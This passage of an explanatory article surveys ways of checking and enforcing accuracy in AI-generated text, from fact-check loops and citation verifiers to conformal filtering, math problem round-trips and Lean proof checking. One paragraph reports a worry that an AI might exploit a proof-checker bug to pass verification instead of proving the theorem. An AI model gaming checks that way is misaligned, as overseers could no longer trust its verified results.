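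The times come from different texts and hardware, and the VeriFastScore figure is calculated from its reported speed-up of 6.6 times, so only the large differences are meaningful. More rules can also slow a check down. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, from AWS's documentation, says that validation takes longer as a policy gains variables, which are the facts its rules refer to.

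### When the verifier becomes more demanding

An and colleagues also measured how requiring translations to agree helps and hurts Amazon's check. They used 1,689 decisions about answers to questions on policy documents, about two thirds of which were right.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
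| One translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Three translations, at least two agree | 16.9% | 2.5% | 93.2% |
| Three translations, all agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |

The strictest rule removed more than half of the false acceptances but also nearly half of the correct answers that had passed. If rejections were random, a correct answer would need about 6.7 attempts to pass instead of 3.6. With three translations per attempt instead of one, the total would rise from 3.6 to about 20.

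Rejections are probably not random, though. If a policy's logical rules have no variable for something in the answer, rewording the answer will not help, and someone has to fix the rules. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of human revision raised the share of correct answers that were accepted from 25.0% to 45.5%. It also eliminated the two false acceptances, although the test had only 62 answers.

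### Cheaper checks first

A loop can save money by running a cheap check before an expensive one. Suppose writing a draft costs 1 unit, a full fact-check costs 13 and a quarter of the drafts pass. An accepted text then costs (1 + 13) ÷ 0.25 = 56 units. Now suppose a quick check that costs 0.1 units, such as comparing the figures with a table, finds a fault in half of the drafts. Only the other half need the full check, so the cost falls to

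(1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 13) ÷ 0.25 = 30.4 units

If several checks err independently, the fastest order starts with the check that takes the least time relative to its chance of rejecting a draft. A fast check that rarely rejects anything can therefore belong after a slower one that often does.

This calculation assumes that the quick check rejects only drafts that the full check would also reject, which is not always true of trained classifiers. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that a small classifier took 10 minutes to check a set of questions and answers that took a multi-step checker about 8 hours. But the classifier missed about a third of the hallucinations and flagged 13% of the sound answers. Using it as a first filter would therefore mean writing about 15% more drafts, and it would be unsafe to let it approve drafts by itself.

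A checker can also skip searches that are unlikely to change the verdict. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a system called FaStFact, which first judges claims by the model's confidence and so searches less. This saves time on the slowest step, but a model can be confident about a false claim, so each skipped search weakens the check.

A smaller model can also take over the slow part. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains one to translate text into logic by imitating a larger model, at between a fifth and a twentieth of the running cost. Such substitutes can be less accurate on individual claims than their overall scores suggest. VeriFastScore's ratings of whole texts correlate well with VeriScore's (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but when it used its own search results, it gave a different verdict on 17.6% of VeriScore's claims and missed another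 15%. That may be good enough for comparing models, but a hard constraint depends on the verdict for each claim.

A system can skip some checks by reusing earlier results. AWS charges for every validation, whatever the result, and suggests storing the results for identical or similar questions. Reusing a verdict is safe only if the answer and the rules are identical, because a single changed number can make the answer wrong.

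### Repairs and parallel drafts

Early checks save the most when the software can keep the good part of a text, but some checks cannot run early. Amazon's check works only on complete responses. In such cases, repairing the finished draft can save nearly as much. In the example with 100 slots, if the verifier identifies the wrong slots and the model rewrites only those, the model still fills about 105 slots in total, and the loop finishes after 2.2 rounds on average. This requires an error message that locates the fault and repairs that do not damage the rest of the text.

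An and colleagues tested repair on policies from six businesses. Amazon's check initially accepted 9% of a model's answers. The software then sent back the reasons for each rejection, and after three rounds of rewriting, the check accepted 46%. Success depended heavily on the reason for rejection. Within five rounds, 69% of the answers that had left out a necessary condition passed, because the solver could give an example of when the answer would be false. Only 25% passed when the translations had disagreed, because the message was then more about the translation than the answer.

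More rounds are unlikely to fix most of the answers that still fail. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a limit of two to five rounds, then returning either the best answer so far with a warning or a default message. The constraint stays hard only with the default message, because the best answer so far has still failed the check.

Writing drafts in parallel shortens the wait but takes more computation. Suppose a fifth of the drafts pass. Writing 14 at once gives a 96% chance that at least one passes, in little more than the time for one draft if enough chips are free. A loop that writes up to 14 drafts one after another has the same chance of success but stops at the first that passes, so it writes only 4.8 on average. The parallel version does about three times as much work. Botta and colleagues point out that a busy provider has no idle chips for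 the extra drafts, and that many providers charge by the token, so the customer pays for all 14.

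## How far can factual accuracy be enforced?

A program can partly guarantee that a text agrees with a given source, because it can compare the two. Truth about the world is harder to guarantee, because the evidence may be missing or wrong. Gupta recounts in *VERITYGATE* (2026) that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for false information its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. A check against the airline's own fare rules might have caught that answer. But if the rules on file had been out of date, the check would have accepted a wrong answer and rejected the right one.

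### When the source is complete

Accuracy is easiest to enforce when another program has already worked out everything the text should report. In Gupta's case study, a solver picks the best one to three credit cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The solver's output typically contains 14 to 22 records, such as a card's annual fee or the card that earns most on restaurant meals. The software compiles separate lists of allowed names and allowed numbers from these records.

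The model writes its explanation as a series of separate claims. For each claim it also has to declare the type of claim, the records that support it, and the names and numbers in it. Four checks, which Gupta calls gates, then test these declarations:

1. Every cited record exists.
2. Every declared name is on the allowed list.
3. Every declared number exactly matches one on the allowed list.
4. The cited records are of the right kind for that type of claim. A comparison of two cards, for example, has to cite a record of which card wins a spending category.

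The table follows two claims through the gates, with the declarations slightly simplified.

| | Accepted claim | Rejected claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text | us-bank-altitude-go "earns $1031.00, credits $0.00, fee $0.00", which leaves a gain of $1031.00 | "citi-strata-elite wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)" |
| Type | Justifying a fee | Comparing cards |
| Gate 1 | Record 5 exists | Record 7 exists |
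| Gate 2 | The card is on the list | **amex-gold is not on the list** |
| Gate 3 | 1031.00 is on the list | 691.60 is on the list |
| Gate 4 | Record 5 is about fees | Record 7 names a category winner |

The software sends the model an error message for each rejected claim and asks for a corrected series. It keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims, deletes the claims that still fail, and shows the customer the rest. Checking 14 claims takes about 9 microseconds, which adds almost nothing to the writing time.

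Gupta tested three models on 150 explanations each, giving them all the records and both lists.

| Model | Claims that passed at first | After one repair | Verified claims per text at first | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

The pass rate rose for every model, though Llama's increase could be due to chance. But Llama and Sonnet had fewer verified claims per text because they wrote fewer claims. Sonnet's average, calculated from these figures, fell from 13.7 to 12.3. The way the software chooses between versions encourages this, since a shorter series tends to contain fewer failures. A second repair made no clear difference for Sonnet. Even after one repair, a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's texts had no verified claims, so a company would need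 a fallback such as a template.

### Why a rejected claim may be true

Almost half of Sonnet's claims failed, but a claim can fail because of a bad citation and still be true. All 841 claims that still failed after the repair failed at gate 4. Only one also had a number that was not on the list, and none had an invented record or a disallowed name. In a smaller test, nearly every claim that failed gate 4 cited a real record of the wrong kind, such as the winner of a spending category in support of a claim about a fee. The original prompt did not explain which claims needed which records, although the error messages did. Three people reviewed 25 of these rejections, and in 22 cases a majority agreed that the cited records did not support the claim. The gate therefore seems fairly accurate about citations.

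Gate 3 rejects some true claims because it compares characters rather than values. For example, it rejected 2400.0 where the list had 2400.00. Some of GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors before repair were false rejections like this, which a programmer could easily prevent.

False acceptances are harder to prevent. The gates check what the model declares, not the sentence the customer reads. One claim mentioning "general purchases", which was not on the list of names, was accepted because the model had left the declarations empty. Gupta recommends checking the prose as well. Even then, a claim could combine allowed items wrongly. Gate 3 checks only whether a number is among the 80 to 110 on a typical list, so a claim that gave one card's fee as another's could pass all four gates.

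A template would avoid this error by taking each fee from the record for that card. Gupta did not test one, but the accepted claim above reads like a filled-in template, so a template might well be the better choice for this job. The gates are more useful when the explanation has to vary in ways a designer cannot foresee.

### When the evidence has to be found

Most texts draw on documents, not on a solver's records, so the software has to find the relevant evidence before it can compare anything. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, describes a system that writes reports from confidential documents, using models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. It writes one section at a time and checks each as follows:

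1. A small language model splits the section into separate claims and replaces words such as "it" with the things they refer to.
2. A search finds the five passages in the documents that are closest in meaning to each claim.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.
4. If at least 80% of the claims are supported, the system accepts the section. Otherwise it searches again for evidence on the failed claims and rewrites the sentences that contain them, up to three times. Its instructions are to remove or weaken a claim if the evidence is still insufficient.

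Each step can introduce errors. The sentence "It still carries trains, cars and pedestrians" from the advertisement for the bridge walk contains three claims, and a search for any of them will probably fail if the splitter leaves "it" in place. If the search misses the one passage about pedestrians, the system will label a true claim "unsupported", which means only that it did not find support.

The 80% threshold makes this a soft constraint, because a section with 20 claims can pass with four that the documents contradict or do not support. Singh found that raising the threshold to 90% improved the scores only a little more. In legal documents, the higher threshold also led the system to reject valid claims whose specialist wording did not appear in the passages it had found. The unnecessary rewriting sometimes made the prose worse.

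Singh tested the system on 60 books, financial reports and court cases. With Mistral 7B as the writer, the checking loop raised AlignScore, a measure of agreement with the source, from 73.3 to 76.7 for books, from 74.2 to 78.5 for financial reports and from 73.7 to 78.3 for court cases. AlignScore is also a trained model that does much the same job as the checker, so it may miss the same errors.

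### Checking citations

References to academic papers should be among the easier facts to check, because public databases list the title, authors and place of publication of most papers. Yet the company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested programs that look for such references. Their collection has 2,526 real and faulty entries. They made most of the faulty ones by altering real entries, for instance by swapping two papers' author lists, or by having a language model invent plausible papers. The first two score columns below give their results on the main test set. The last column gives a score calculated for a conference where 2% of references are faulty, which they consider realistic.

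| Verifier | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
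| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The shares in the last column are low because faulty references are rare. Among 1,000 references with 20 faulty ones, Sonnet would catch 18 but also flag about 158 real ones. Someone has to check all 176, because each flag amounts to an accusation of misconduct or carelessness against a named author. At five minutes each, the checks would take nearly 15 hours. Most of the language models took between 1 and 10 seconds per reference, so human review would take up most of the time.

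Giving a model access to databases can make it less reliable. In one round of tests, Sonnet wrongly flagged 12.7% of real references from memory and 43.1% when it could look them up. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. But because each database covers only part of the literature, a real paper is often missing from at least one. They recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

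The system in the last row of the table uses searches more carefully. The rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Sonnet, which can then look them up. But the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat the last two rows as an upper limit on what such a system would achieve elsewhere.

Recent papers cause further false alarms. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% in the main test, where nearly all the papers were from 2021 to 2023. Many models seem to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. Newer models will recognize these papers but will have the same problem with later ones.

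It is also unclear what should count as a hallucinated citation. A real paper listed under the wrong conference is an error, but perhaps not a fabrication, and the definition used changes which verifier comes first. None of these programs checks whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. That requires reading the paper, which raises the same difficulties with splitting claims and finding passages.

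### Deleting doubtful claims

When there is no source to check against, software can still estimate which claims are doubtful and delete them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a statistical guarantee. The developer first picks a tolerated error rate, α, and gathers n sample questions for calibration. The method then has five steps:

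1. For each sample question, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question. Each claim's score is the number of those answers that support it, with a small adjustment to break ties.
3. A person marks every claim right or wrong. The answer's cutoff is the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, because deleting everything at or below that score leaves only right claims. If nothing is wrong, nothing has to go.
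4. The software sorts the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the chosen cutoff, and GPT-4 joins the rest into prose.

Suppose there are nine sample questions and α is 20%. Then (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the software picks the eighth-lowest cutoff. The new answer also has a cutoff, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same mix as the samples, its cutoff is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. Eight times out of ten it is no higher than the chosen cutoff, and the software then deletes every wrong claim, so the answer is entirely right with a probability of at least 80%.

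This argument does not depend on how good the scores are. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the software would have to delete many more correct claims. An answer with no claims left also counts as correct.

With n marked questions, the smallest possible α is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 marked questions, and no number gives 100%. The method can't provide a hard constraint, but a publisher can use it to know how often to expect errors.

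### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each text. Suppose half of the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones. The system could be right for 98% of the first group and 62% of the second and still meet its 80% target. For a reader who asks only about obscure people, it would be wrong 38% of the time, nearly twice the 20% that the target allows.

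The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of sample questions, while a developer normally has just one set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the measured accuracy typically varied by about 9 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from having only 25 test questions, but a small calibration set can also be misleading. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

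The researchers graded GPT-4's answers to 50 questions in each of three categories. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it was correct. The figures are approximate.

| Task | Entirely right before | Entirely right after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Competition mathematics | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

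The deleted claims were often specific. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy included a date and place of birth and award nominations. The filtered version omitted these details but kept claims about his newspaper, books and teaching. For the Japanese actor Katsunosuke Hori, the system kept little more than his profession and his work in anime and video games. It deleted every claim about a Colombian high jumper and recommended a search engine instead. The filtered answers are safer, but they omit details a reader may want, such as Valpy's date of birth.

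### Keeping an argument connected

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The model's second step calculates the slope from two of the points, and its third step sets that slope equal to an earlier one. The original method deleted the second step but kept the third. The remaining claims were all true, but the argument no longer made sense because the third step referred to a calculation that was missing.

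Their method uses GPT-4o to map which steps depend on which. If the software deletes a step, it also deletes everything that relied on it. The calibration works as before but uses a stricter standard. Each step must follow from the problem, accepted knowledge or earlier steps. On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered answers met this standard, and filtering kept close to 80% of the original claims.

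A correct argument may still stop before the end. At that setting, only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final result. But the model can use the remaining steps to produce a better answer. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated their filter to tolerate 5% errors and had the model complete the filtered work, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. When the work was filtered with the original method instead, the error rate fell only to 26%.

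The method does not suit biographies, because a person's birthplace does not depend on their profession. The researchers tried to map the dependencies in biographies and got nonsensical results.

### Making claims vaguer

Making a claim less specific can also make it more likely to be true. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme have a model answer the same question 100 times and group answers that mean the same thing. They start with the most common answer and add those closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the 100. Another model then writes a single claim that is true if any answer in the set is true. For example, if the model mostly dated an event to 2020 but sometimes to 2019, the claim might become "around 2020".

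The model most often gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. The next version of the answer was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and the one after that was a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine. Each version covers more possible birthplaces than the one before, so it is more likely to be true but less useful to someone planning a visit.

Calibration sets the share of answers that the claim has to cover. Its guarantee is somewhat stronger than the original method's. At a confidence level the developer chooses, the average error rate stays below a set limit for the particular calibration set in use, though this is still an average over questions.

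Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to do the rewriting directly. It left the date of American independence unchanged at every level of caution they show. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" and, at a higher level, to "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is very hard to prove wrong but uninformative.

Accuracy scores can hide this loss. The researchers report that a small model using their method beat GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions on which GPT-4o scores 38.2%. But they changed the scoring so that it did not penalise vague answers. The result shows that the model can give vague answers when it is uncertain, which is useful, but not that it has more factual knowledge than GPT-4o.

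### Current rates of error and abstention

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, and developers now train models to do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining carries no penalty.

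When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to the company (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The same page gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

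The page does not list abstention rates, but the other figures allow estimates for two of the leading models. These estimates group partly right answers with unanswered questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | About 69% |

Fable gives more right answers than any other model on the page, but also more than four times as many wrong ones as Carbon. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses more than about half a point, Carbon scores higher, even though it leaves over a third of the questions without a full answer.

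## How can generated mathematics be made right?

A school word problem has to read naturally and have exactly one right answer. A calculator can check the arithmetic, but not whether the text describes that arithmetic.

### One equation, four problems

Suppose a teacher wants a problem for the equation 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5. A language model could write any of these:

| Problem | Fault | Check that catches it |
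|---|---|---|
| Four friends split a $30 taxi fare equally. How much does each pay? | None | – |
| Four friends each pay $30 for a taxi. How much do they pay altogether? | Wrong operation: 30 × 4 = 120 | Work out the equation from the text and compare it with the original |
| Some friends split a $30 taxi fare equally. How much does each pay? | Missing quantity | Look for every number in the equation, or ask a solver for a single answer |
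| A teacher divides 30 children into 4 equal teams. How many are in each team? | Impossible answer: 7.5 children | Require a whole number for things that cannot be divided |

A calculator alone can't catch the error here, because 30 ÷ 4 is 7.5. The problem about the teams contains both numbers and describes the right division, so it fails only the last check. That check also requires some knowledge of the world, because a rule that banned all fractions would reject the taxi fare too.

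Generated problems sometimes lack a quantity needed to solve them. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (2026) describes a system that writes physics problems from equations that a program has already validated, but the language model still sometimes left a variable out of the question. *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a trained model to discard problems that look unsolvable. That model sometimes keeps unsolvable problems and discards good ones, but a discarded good problem can be replaced by writing another.

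### Training a generator with an equation reader

An early attempt to keep the prose and the equation together used two models. Wang, Lan and Baraniuk (2021), in *Math Word Problem Generation with Mathematical Consistency and Problem Context Constraints*, trained the small model GPT-2 to write a problem from an equation and some keywords. A second GPT-2 read the problem and tried to recover the equation. Training minimised the sum

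loss = language loss + α × equation loss + β × keyword loss

The language loss is the usual one for predicting the next token, and the keyword loss keeps the list of keywords short. α and β set the weight of each part. The equation loss is

equation loss = − Σ log P(eₜ | problem, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the symbols of the original equation. It is large when the reader finds that equation unlikely, so training pushes the generator towards problems from which the reader can recover it. Training works by small adjustments, and drawing a token is all or nothing, so the researchers used a smooth approximation to the draw.

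They tested the method on three collections of problems. They again measured language quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written text. Equation accuracy is the share of problems from which a reader recovered the exact original equation.

| System | Arithmetic: BLEU | Arithmetic: equation | MAWPS: BLEU | MAWPS: equation | Math23K: BLEU | Math23K: equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
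| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | 35.1 | 39.9% | 59.2 | 58.5% | 27.5 | 43.8% |
| Transformer network | 33.9 | 40.5% | 55.4 | 58.8% | 30.1 | 50.9% |
| GPT-2 alone | 31.6 | 40.3% | 50.4 | 51.2% | 32.5 | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 with both additions | 33.8 | 45.3% | 59.6 | 55.7% | 32.9 | 50.5% |
| Human-written problems | – | 76.9% | – | 75.5% | – | 67.2% |

The additions raised equation accuracy over GPT-2 alone by 5.0, 4.5 and 0.7 points. The transformer was even more accurate on two collections, but largely because it copied existing problems, which usually fit their equations because people wrote them to match. Only 2.5% of its MAWPS problems and 39% of its Math23K problems were new, compared with 64% and 96% for the full method.

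The last row shows that the reader failed on a quarter to a third of problems written by people, so the other scores are probably too low. The scores may also favor the full method, because its generator was trained with the same kind of reader. Wang and colleagues concede that problems with high scores are often unanswerable or inconsistent with the equation, and the equation loss is only a soft constraint.

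### The round trip

A round-trip check tests each problem after the model has written it. Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *MathCAMPS*, used one to build a large set of problems for studying how language models learn mathematics. The method has five steps:

1. A program takes a skill from the American school curriculum, such as adding and subtracting within 20, and builds a random problem in symbols. It removes any statement that the answer does not depend on.
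2. A solver, usually the algebra program SymPy, calculates the answer.
3. GPT-4 turns the symbols into a story, often on a random theme such as a pirate ship.
4. GPT-4 receives only the story and translates it back into symbols.
5. The solver calculates the answer to the recovered problem, and the software discards the story if the two answers differ.

The second taxi problem would come back as 30 × 4, and the software would discard it because 120 is not 7.5.

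The researchers solved 245 stories by hand and found 30 (12.2%) unfaithful, meaning that the answer to the story was not the answer to the original symbols. The check caught 25 of these 30 and also discarded 7 of the 215 faithful stories. Of the 213 remaining stories, 208 (97.7%) were faithful. The paper gives 210 out of 215, which doesn't fit its other counts but comes to the same percentage.

Each of the five false acceptances must have involved two matching errors, one in writing the story and one in reading it. Suppose the equation is 12 + 4 = 16 and GPT-4 writes "Ben has 12 stickers, 4 more than Amy. How many does Amy have?" The right answer is 8, but if GPT-4 then reads "more" as a sign to add, it recovers 12 + 4 and the story passes.

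GPT-4 both wrote and read the stories, so its reading errors were likely to match its writing errors, and they seem to have done so. It misread only 3% of the faithful stories badly enough to fail them, but it misread at least 17% of the unfaithful ones in the way that restored the original answer. Unfaithful stories may also be harder to read, which could explain some of the difference.

A reader can also hide a fault by repairing it. Suppose a story is meant to express 6 × 12 but asks how many eggs are in six boxes without giving the number per box. A model that reads the story and assumes a dozen per box will recover 6 × 12, although the story has no definite answer. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of programs that translate mathematics into formal languages, calls this "silent correction".

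Finally, the check compares answers, not symbols. If the original is 2 + 2 and the story describes 2 × 2, both answers are 4. The hand check also compared answers, so it would have missed such cases. Changing the numbers and solving both versions again would expose most of them, since 3 + 2 and 3 × 2 have different answers.

### What teachers find

A story can match its equation and still be a bad problem. For *MATHWELL* (Christ, Kropko and Hartvigsen, 2024), teachers judged 250 problems from each of several models. The models were given no equation, and with each problem they wrote a short program to calculate the answer. One of them, also called MATHWELL, is Meta's Llama 2 70B further trained on problems that teachers had approved. The middle two columns appear to count only the solvable problems.

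| Model | Solvable | Right answer | Suitable for pupils | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.8% | 95.8% | 84.4% | 78.8% |
| MATHWELL | 89.2% | 96.9% | 86.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.0% | 89.5% | 75.5% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 | 84.0% | 89.5% | 81.0% | 62.4% |

All four models did worst on suitability. The most common complaint was that a problem was strange or unrealistic, which would presumably include a problem involving 7.5 children. Calculating the answers by program helped only when the program ran, and for GPT-4 Turbo and MATHWELL a third of the programs did not. Christ and colleagues estimate that only about half of these two models' problems both satisfied the teachers and came with a working program.

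Suitability is also difficult to turn into a hard constraint because teachers disagree about it. When more than one teacher rated a problem during the project, they agreed 85% of the time on whether it was solvable, but only 75% of the time on whether it was suitable.

These models are now old, but a test of newer, fairly small ones found a similar gap. In *VeriMath*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions for the final year of school in Vietnam, then check and repair its own work. The software accepted a question only after three successful checks in a row. One question asked where a curve has a slope of −3, and the model's answer was x = −4. The check showed that x = 4 was also right, so the model added the condition that x is negative.

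Both models in the test, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, produced an accepted question for 47 of 50 requests. Teachers then judged only 57% and 56% of the questions they reviewed to be ready for use. They marked about 95% as mathematically correct, so most of the failures concerned difficulty or clarity. But "correct" seems to have been a loose standard, because the most common specific fault was an invalid problem statement. Reviewers flagged that 14 times and a wrong answer twice.

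Teachers also miss errors. One multiple-choice question asked for the equation of a plane and offered 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 as option A and −5x + 2y + 3z = 0 as option C. Both equations describe the same plane, because multiplying the first by −1 gives the second. The question passed the model's checks, and both teachers who reviewed it marked it mathematically correct, though they rejected it for poor presentation. An algebra program could have found the duplicate by comparing the four options.

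### What a proof checker establishes

Proofs written in a formal language from the start can meet a much stricter standard. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. Every definition and step in a Lean proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Since it should never accept an invalid step, a model can generate any number of drafts without raising the risk that the kernel will accept an invalid proof.

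Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines in older proof languages. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

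The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes several that AI models found in 2026, both in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner has seen no AI try this without being told to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its soundness.

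### The formal statement and the intended one

Even when a proof is valid, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

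Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a translator wrote that for any positive a, b and c, *some* power n of 3 or more makes aⁿ + bⁿ different from cⁿ. The proof takes one line. If n = 3 fails, then a³ + b³ = c³, so c is larger than both a and b, and n = 4 works because c⁴ = c × a³ + c × b³, which is more than a⁴ + b⁴. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

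One way to find such errors is to test what follows from a statement. The real theorem implies that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, while the weak version does not. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, automated such tests and tried them on 2,183 statements, some with deliberate errors. Their method caught 89.6% of the faulty translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3%, and Lean's check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2%. Because their method misses about one fault in ten, it is useful for sorting drafts but far less reliable than the kernel.

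A proof may also come with code that proves something else. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Other statements are correct as far as anyone knows, but very long. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of basic symmetry groups, in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

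### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is much easier to state. It says that the zeta function, apart from its known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is zero only at points whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

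Confirmation took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
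4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche.

Only the first of these requires people to understand what the words mean. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, so a person who trusts Mathlib's definitions has very little to read.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in separate checks at the University of Waterloo, all the files compiled, and Lean's kernel and a second checker accepted the proof. A proof can pass such checks by declaring an unproved claim to be an axiom, so Rubinstein also listed the axioms this one used and found only Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker took less than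 28 minutes.

Lean's guarantee covers only what is in the code. Nine days later, Axiom Math extended the result to a wider family of functions in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). That proof relies on three published results that Axiom Math did not translate into Lean. Lean confirms that the new theorem follows from them, but readers still depend on the human mathematicians who checked those three results.

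### Certainty without an explanation

We can be certain that a proof is correct long before anyone can follow it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it, but the original was just as certain to be correct. Being short doesn't make a proof readable either. The edition that Sernau's team prepared for human readers is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

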